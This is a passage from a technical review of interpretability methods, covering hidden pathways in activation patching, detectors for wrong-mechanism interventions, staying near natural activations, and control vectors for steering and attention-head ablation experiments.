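A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. If a weight matrix $W$ gives $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ has no downstream effect, whatever the length of $v$. MLP blocks have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the last step of each MLP block maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. A departure can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a value. Changing 3 to 1 then makes no difference, even if 1 never occurs in that context.

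Grant and colleagues show the harmful case in a circuit small enough to check by hand. It takes four numbers and has three units, each of which outputs zero when its formula is negative:

- Unit 1: $0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5$
- Unit 2: $x_2 - 0.5$
- Unit 3: $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$

The circuit answers A if the outputs sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

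| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference vector changes both B answers to A. On the first B input, it works only through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. On the second, it works through unit 1, which the circuit also uses for one of the natural A inputs. A researcher who saw only the answers would count both changes as evidence for the same mechanism.

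Grant and colleagues then moved the first edited input to the nearest point between the two natural A inputs, and the answer went back to B. They take this as confirmation that the edit originally worked because it departed from the natural inputs. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A inputs, and the circuit doesn't recognize it as A. As with mean ablation, an average of natural activations can be unnatural, so a failure at that point is weak evidence about how the circuit normally works.

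A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit with a third answer, C, a context signal below 1 never produces C on natural inputs, but after the edit any signal above 0.75 does. Tests with weaker signals would not reveal this effect. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, although no one can test them all.

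Whether a pathway is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a vector can make the circuit output A, it doesn't matter that the vector acted through unit 3. But the result is misleading if the researcher claims that the circuit normally recognizes A this way.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way to open a hidden pathway. Patching along a single direction $v$ of length one replaces an activation $h_B$ with

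$$h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v$$

where $h_A$ comes from another run. The problem arises when $v$ combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but normally never varies.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The first hidden value is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant (always 0), so the output depends on $x$ only through the third. Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no component along the third value, changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had copied the third value.

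Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the apple task, where the model has to track which of two names comes first. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to tracking this order. Makelov's group used DAS to learn one direction among that block's neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the other name.

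| What the patch replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly increased the gap, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the gap. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores eliminated most of that effect. If the model normally uses the direction, removing that part should make little difference, as was the case in the residual stream.

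Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block only needs one direction that varies with the signal and another that can affect the output. The effect was even stronger when they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the block's learned computation. In GPT2-XL, they also found patches that changed recalled facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but had no effect once the disconnected part was removed. Changing a fact by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact in that layer.

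Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same test rejects plainly genuine directions. In the copying network, patching the third hidden value changes the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, patching raised the output only to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

That loss comes from shortening the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one, which restores the output to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects its single output. The copying network is therefore too small for the test to distinguish genuine directions from misleading ones, so the example doesn't undermine the GPT-2 result.

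Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result is too weak to need an explanation. The learned MLP direction flipped the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can halve the logit gap without mattering, for instance by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The gap here was much larger, about 3.5 logits. Removing 47% of it reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6:1, a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

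Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer and might not work for any other fact. The experiment still shows that a successful patch on one pair is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact, but we can conclude little from it about directions learned from many examples and tested on new ones.

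Both sides agree that the geometry is common but disagree on whether to call it an illusion. Wu and colleagues see the geometry as a fact about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues concede that a block could contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every block where such patches work.

In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network computes $h_1 - h_2 + (h_3 + h_4)/2$. On natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so they cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the output. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, while another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second input to the first changes the output to −1, the expected answer. But the patch does this by separating two values that always move together, so we can't infer from its success what the network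 does on natural inputs.

### Can distance from natural activations reveal the problem?

In an ordinary model, no one knows which interventions succeeded through the wrong mechanism, so a detector can't be checked against known cases. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

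Each planted unit reads the normalized input $x$ of a later MLP block and computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the unit stays silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It becomes active only when an intervention pushes the input further along $u$ than ordinary prompts do.

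Liu and Chen used four pathway designs. In the three visible designs, an active pathway pushes individual units outside their normal range. Depending on the design, these are new units that are normally silent, one existing neuron, or 64 existing neurons. In the in-range design, the pathway acts on 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual. If a successful intervention no longer gave the expected answer when they switched the pathway off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway.

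They scored detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks such pairs backwards more often than not.

On the gender task, two distance measures did worse than guessing in every model, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. One was the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). An AUROC of 0.21 means that a wrong-mechanism success looks more natural than a genuine one in 79% of pairs. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can trigger a pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Reversing the score wouldn't give a reliable detector,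 because on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.62.

Distance was more useful for finding pathway-driven decisions among all interventions, including failed ones, with a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 for the visible designs. But researchers draw conclusions from successful interventions, and the measure fails on those.

Outlier dimensions are another reason to distrust Euclidean distance, although Liu and Chen did not test this. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 20, two natural activations typically differ by about 28.3 in that dimension alone. Shifting another dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.5, by 5 moves it ten standard deviations but increases the distance only from 28.3 to 28.7. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction relative to its natural variation. It did better in some settings, but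 its AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a different test, which takes the part of an edit that leaves the fitted surface, adds it to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Its AUROC in the benchmark ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, already uses a check of this kind. It flags patches whose activations are far from natural ones by Mahalanobis distance, and labels them harmless if the patch had a small effect and harmful if it had a large one. It would not flag a patch that gave the right answer through the wrong mechanism if the activation stayed close to natural ones.

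*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more careful check in Gemma 3. After steering, patching or adding noise, the cosine similarity to the original activation stayed above 0.99, and the norm stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. These limits are looser than they seem, because activations from different trials at the same position usually had cosine similarities above 0.997. The better evidence comes from the next token position, where the same interventions moved activations about as far but had a very different effect on stated confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it can't exclude a hidden pathway that only an edit at the first position can open. Testing a random direction of the same length can't exclude one either, because a random direction would rarely point along such a pathway.

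### Testing what happens downstream

The alternative that Liu and Chen propose, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests whether the answer survives when later neurons have to stay within their normal ranges. It has four steps:

1. Run natural prompts and group them by the model's answer. For each group, record the range of every MLP neuron after the edited layer, at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
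2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin, the logit gap between the two possible answers.
3. Repeat the intervention while clamping each later neuron to its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the one before.
4. Divide the loss of margin by the median margin on natural prompts.

If natural prompts have a median margin of 4 and clamping reduces an intervention's margin from 3 to 1, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A departure that doesn't affect later layers gets a score of zero. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases. At those thresholds, the three distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless departures, while the clamping test flagged none.

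The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions in the language models. The last column shows a variant that, before clamping, projects each layer's neuron values onto a surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural examples.

| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
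| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

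Clamping works well for visible pathways, partly because of how the experiment is designed. Newly added units have a normal range of exactly zero, so clamping switches them off, which is nearly the same operation that defines the correct label. The in-range design is the real test because no single neuron's activation is unusual, and clamping alone mostly fails there. Projection helps in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but for gender in Qwen no detector was reliably better than guessing.

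The exact numbers are less stable than they appear in the table. When Liu and Chen pooled interventions from different GPT-2 configurations on the gender task, the clamping test's AUROC for visible pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Running one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU cut the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and changed one detector's AUROC by 0.21. The general pattern held across random seeds.

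The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token. An edit that weakens an attention sink at another position could change the output through attention without pushing any of those neurons out of range.

### How often do interventions use hidden pathways?

Learned interventions are especially prone to this problem because DAS rewards any direction that produces the right answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways and found that 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task came mainly from the pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. The genuine signal for agreement is strong in GPT-2, so a shortcut offered less advantage there.

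They then barred DAS from using the genuine direction or the 32 directions along which activations vary most. On the gender task in GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with visible pathways, and all of those successes came mainly from a pathway. Directions learned in an unmodified model could also trigger the pathways if the researchers multiplied the change by up to four. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of such successes on the gender task came mainly from visible pathways.

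Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on unmodified models and counted successes that scored above 1, meaning that activity outside the normal range contributed more than a typical natural margin. The share of such successes was at most 0.8% in every model and task for standard patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS.

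Restricted DAS gave a similar result in the Pythia models. When Liu and Chen excluded only the genuine direction and the most variable direction in Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. Most likely, the genuine signal is spread over more directions than the two they excluded.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1 under the same restriction. All came from edits at the final token in layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced only two such cases in 808 successes. They involved neurons that are normally active but were outside their usual range, and the edited activations were 2.5 to 7 times further from the fitted natural surface than those from ordinary patches at the same place. These are unconfirmed candidates for a right answer through the wrong mechanism, because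 clamping can also disturb a genuine computation.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the visible designs but at most 2.6% for the in-range design. Ordinary interventions could often rely on unusual combinations of normal neuron values, and this test would almost never detect it.

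### Can researchers keep interventions near natural activations?

One approach is to move along the surface where natural activations lie. If the activations for the twelve months form a circle, a straight line from January to July passes through the centre, where no month lies, while a path around the circle stays among natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a surface to the activations, chooses a point on it, and replaces the model's activation with that point. Norm-preserving steering constrains activations much less, since most points with a normal norm are not on the surface.

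This requires a good fit for every concept under study. *MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts, requires less, because it only estimates the directions in which natural activations vary near a given point. Its hypothesis is that edits along the surface preserve other concepts better than unrestricted edits with the same effect on the target. The estimated directions are accurate only for small steps. On a circle, a tangent step half as long as the radius ends outside the circle by about 12% of the radius. Preserving other concepts also doesn't show that the model's normal mechanism produced the change in the target concept.

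Generative models can learn the distribution of activations without assuming its shape. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. To correct a steered activation, they rescale it to standard units, mix it half and half with random noise, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but also removes more of the intended change.

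The correction made text more fluent at the same strength of the target concept in tests of sentiment, autoencoder features and personas. With an "evil" persona vector in the 8-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of 3 with the correction gave the same fluency as a coefficient of 2 without it, although both scored only 34 out of 100.

The diffusion model's samples were more realistic for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 8-billion-parameter one. Luo and colleagues measured this by Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and variation of generated and real activations. For the smaller model, the distance was 0.53, close to the 0.22 between two sets of real activations and far below the 1.99 for autoencoder reconstructions. For the larger model, it was 5.93, closer to the autoencoder's 6.91 than to the 2.60 between two sets of real activations.

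The correction also doesn't cover the sink token, because Luo and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-sequence token from training. The model never learned what that token's activations look like, so applying the correction there could destroy a massive activation. The model also treats each token separately, so a corrected activation may be normal in general but wrong for the surrounding text. Because the correction changes the activation further, a better result no longer comes from the original steering vector alone.

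Researchers can instead train the intervention itself to stay close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS training loss. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they average natural activations that have the feature values the patch is supposed to produce. With $h^*$ for that average, the term is

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h^* \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*)$$

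Giving this term a small weight reduced divergence in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The learned directions also transferred better to new classes.

This method needs natural examples with exactly the right feature values, and the average of those examples may not be natural. It also penalizes harmless departures from natural activations as much as harmful ones. In the planted-pathway benchmark, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often stayed closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one, so a smaller distance at the edited layer does not guarantee the right mechanism.

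A penalty on later layers addresses the problem more directly. Liu and Chen trained DAS in GPT-2 to keep later MLP activity close to its values on natural prompts with the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that came mainly from the pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, so DAS had found the model's own mechanism.

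The penalty worked only when that mechanism was available. When the search could not use the genuine direction but could use a pathway through one existing neuron, the penalty cut the success rate from 66% to 17%, but every remaining success still came mainly from that pathway. So even with the penalty, a researcher who searches the wrong part of the activation space may still find a direction that seems to work. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only in GPT-2.

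## Which controls separate a specific effect from general disruption?

A steering vector may change the output because of the concept it represents, or because any vector of similar length would have the same effect. A control repeats the intervention with a vector that shares some properties of the original, such as its length, but doesn't represent the concept. If both vectors have the same effect, the shared properties are enough to explain it. Ablation experiments need a similar comparison, in which other components are ablated.

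### A ladder of controls

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) ran three such controls on a large set of steering results. The study built difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say), in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layers and strengths on separate data, which gave 109 operating points to test. The outcome was the probability that the model picks the answer showing the behaviour from two options. Steering moved this probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average shift for each control was at most about 0.003.

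The last column of the table shows how often the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its control vectors, pooled over the four models.

| Control | What it shares with the steering vector | What it can rule out | Steering did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same norm | Length | Length alone explains the effect | 96% |
| Shuffled labels, same norm | Length, texts and method | Any contrast within these texts would do | 72.5% |
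| Unrelated concept, same norm | Length and a real meaning | Any meaningful direction would do | Not tested this way |
| Random direction, same disturbance | Amount of change in unrelated outputs | General disruption explains the effect | 84% |

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem because, for all three controls, a direction and its exact opposite are equally likely, so large effects in both directions can cancel. The percentiles are more informative because they reflect the spread, but Raj drew only 20 control vectors of each kind per operating point. A steering vector no better than its controls would still beat all 20 one time in 21, so no single operating point can reach a p-value below 0.048. Raj treats the percentages as descriptive for this reason.

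Raj calls the fourth control the strongest, yet shuffled labels were harder to beat. The ladder combines two separate choices, the control vector's direction and its length. Researchers can match the disturbance for any direction, so the most demanding test uses shuffled or unrelated concept vectors and also matches their disturbance.

### Why is a random direction a weak control?

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. Suppose that real activations vary mostly along 50 directions. A random vector of length 10 then extends about 1.1 into the space they span, while a steering vector of the same length, made from real activations, may lie almost entirely within it. The steering vector would then push about nine times as far in the directions that the model uses.

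In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed that real activations sit on plateaus, where the output barely responds until a perturbation reaches a certain size, and that some directions, particularly those of features, are more sensitive than others. To test this, they perturbed GPT-2 small's activations at an early layer and measured the change at the end of the model. A random vector may therefore have no effect because it leaves the activation on the plateau, while a concept vector of the same length moves the activation off it.

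Later work supported both ideas. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied regions where the output stays stable. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes towards activations from other texts than to pushes in random directions. It also found that artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

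A dispute about sparse autoencoders shows that the choice of baseline can change a result. As *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts, Gurnee found that the errors autoencoders make in reconstructing activations harmed a model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same length did, which made the errors look pathological. The effect disappeared when other researchers replaced the random baseline.

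Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a problem with an earlier baseline, which moved the original activation $x$ towards another activation $y$. Moving along $y - x$ removes part of $x$ as well as adding $y$, and it changed the output more than moving along the difference between two other activations. With a baseline that leaves out $x$ but matches how real activations vary, they no longer found the autoencoder errors unusually harmful.

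In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended this work to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model crossed a threshold. On one measure, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive one. They then asked whether concept directions are special by comparing pairs of them with mixtures. If the pure directions cross the threshold at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and a mixture with proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ crosses it at $\alpha$, they fit an exponent $p$ such that

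$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, a mixture needs no larger a push than the pure directions, once the researchers allow for each direction's sensitivity. A larger $p$ means the model responds more readily to the pure directions than to mixtures. In Gemma-2-9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for contrasts such as male and female, and 2.03 for random directions. This difference is consistent across models but small. At $p = 2.42$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 6% larger than either pure direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus might reflect general robustness instead of a mechanism that protects features.

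Their strictest baseline is also useful for steering. They pair real texts at random, average the activation differences from 30 pairs, and scale the result to length one. This random-difference vector varies the way real activations do, but no single concept separates the two sides of the pairs. Its exponent was 2.05, close to that of a random direction.

### When random vectors change the behaviour

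Random vectors can also produce the target behaviour, so a comparison with the unsteered model is misleading. In *Steering the Language Axis* (August 2026), Srivastav steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same norm. In the opposite direction, steering cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%. However, some of the larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English under random vectors.

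These models may default to English when disrupted. Removing the language component from the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, without adding anything representing English, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. Srivastav also found that, in every comparison involving English, steering towards it worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. A vector that only disrupts such a model could therefore be mistaken for an "English" vector. Testing both directions and subtracting the effect of random vectors guards against this. Studies of whether models can detect an injected concept need the same precautions.

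*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found a similar effect with a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector raised the logit gap in favour of the less sycophantic answer by 4.23. Random directions, though almost perpendicular to the vector, raised it by 1.12 on average, about 26% as much. Chance alignment with the vector is unlikely to explain this, because it would lower the gap about as often as it raised it. The disturbance itself apparently made the model less inclined to agree with the user.

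### Shuffled labels and near-copies

A shuffled-label control uses the same texts and method as the original vector. For each pair of examples, the researcher swaps the positive and negative labels with probability one half, then averages the differences as before. The resulting vector should no longer favour the concept, but it can still point close to the original vector or its opposite.

Suppose that each pair's difference has length 10 and extends 6 along the steering vector. With 100 pairs and random signs, the average typically has length 1 and extends about 0.6 along the steering vector in one direction or the other, a cosine of about ±0.6. With 10,000 pairs, both lengths shrink to a tenth and the cosine stays the same. Scaling the shuffled vector up to the original length then restores a strong push along the concept. Luo and colleagues derive the general rule that the typical cosine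 is about

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the steering direction scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In Qwen3-14B, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. About a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector.

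Four of the shuffled vectors beat the steering vector, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, and fails the study's threshold of 0.01. But all four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the steering vector, so these controls were near-copies of it. Luo and colleagues keep the failed result because shuffling can still be a valid statistical test, but they recommend publishing the cosines alongside it. Similar alignment may explain why Raj's steering vectors beat shuffled vectors less often than they beat random ones.

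When all control vectors are pooled, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. A wide range of directions therefore works almost as well as the original. The experiment supports the claim that the general direction matters, but it can't show that this vector is the model's own representation of the concept.

### Unrelated concept vectors

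Steering with a vector for another concept tests whether any meaningful direction would have the same effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used this control on function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that help with a task. They gave the model a prompt whose examples had scrambled answers, added the vector at one layer, and measured how far the model moved towards the right answer. A score of 1 means that adding the vector helped as much as replacing the last token's activations, at that layer and all later ones, with those from a prompt with correct examples.

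| Vector, all of the same length | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three structured comparison vectors | −0.316 to 0.085, including random | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction | Within the range above | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the task's own function vector worked. In Qwen, all three structured control vectors did at least as well as that vector, so a researcher whose only control was a random direction would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific. Two of the three were differences between activations on correct and scrambled examples of the same task, and the third was another task's function vector. Only the success of the third is evidence against a role for the task.

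Even the specific result in Llama is weak evidence about how the model normally works. In Llama, the function vectors were 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two prompts, and in Qwen they were 77 times as long. When Shih and colleagues scaled them down to the natural length, the scores fell to 0.017 and 0.007.

One unrelated vector isn't enough as a control, because concepts can be related in ways that a researcher does not expect. Raj steered with the vector for each of seven behaviours, at a strength of 0.2 times the residual norm, and measured the effect on the other six. The average size of the change was at most 0.036 at about 42% of the models' depth and at most 0.016 at the other depths tested. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to have similar effects, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. A vector with a low cosine similarity to the target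 vector is therefore a better candidate for a control, but it may still change the target behaviour.

### Matching the disturbance to unrelated outputs

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) added random vectors at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each 1% as long as the activation there. On arithmetic prompts, the change in the logits per unit of added length was 3.5 times as large at the last layer as at the second-to-last.

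Researchers can instead measure the disturbance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If $p(t)$ is the unsteered model's probability for next token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the steered model's, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero if steering changes nothing. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and steering changes this to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1. Researchers average it over neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. For a small coefficient $c$ and a vector $v$ of length one, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

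$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. Doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the divergence. Equal norms fix $c$ but not the sensitivity, so a random vector usually needs a different coefficient from the steering vector to cause the same disturbance.

Luo and colleagues scaled each vector to a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11, using only neutral prompts so that the scaling could not favour the target behaviour. Raj matched random vectors to within 10% of the steering vector's divergence on 48 prompts about the other behaviours. The matching succeeded for almost all vectors in three of the models but for only 82% in Mistral. Researchers should report such failures, because the unmatched vectors may be the ones that the model absorbs most easily.

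Matching on KL divergence works poorly when the target behaviour shows up in every text. A vector that makes a model write French should change its predictions on neutral prompts, so a large divergence there is part of the intended effect. KL divergence also measures only how much the predictions change, so one vector might spoil the grammar while another with the same divergence changes the topic.

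Separate tests of ability are therefore still necessary. Raj chose settings that kept the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points, but they still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 10 points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 individual results showed a statistically clear drop.

### Does the outcome match the claim?

Better control vectors do not help if the outcome measures something other than the claimed concept. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. Across all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict users in general rather than correct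 their mistakes.

Reversing the vector is another easy check. This should roughly reverse the effect of a concept vector, while a general disturbance should have a similar effect in either direction. In Qwen3-14B, the anti-sycophancy vector changed the logit gap by +4.23 and its negative changed it by −3.90. This is strong evidence that direction matters, even though the same vector failed the shuffled-label test.

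A failed test is informative only if a real effect could have passed it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. The vector passed all their tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Controls for ablating attention heads

An ablation can go wrong before the question of controls arises, if the code removes something other than the intended head. In October 2026, Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each attention block there has 12 heads, and each head produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. An output projection maps these vectors to 768 coordinates and adds them up:

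$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

Ablating head 3 means setting $z_3$ to zero before the projection. The faulty code set the third group of 64 coordinates in $o$ to zero, after the projection had mixed the heads. That edit removes a slice of every head's output and leaves most of head 3's contribution in place. It could also make a head look important only because its slice contains an outlier dimension.

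Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, where the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the measured effects were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five would also have no overlap 84% of the time, so the faulty ranking was about as useful as a random one.

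The outcome measure must also be able to register a change in performance. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly and none of the arithmetic questions in a comparison task. Accuracy on arithmetic therefore can't fall, and accuracy on copying can stay the same even when the model gets worse at it. Ablating each of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. That drop reduces a typical probability from about 44% to 29%, and the right word may still be the most likely one. Huang therefore used log-probability for all the comparisons.

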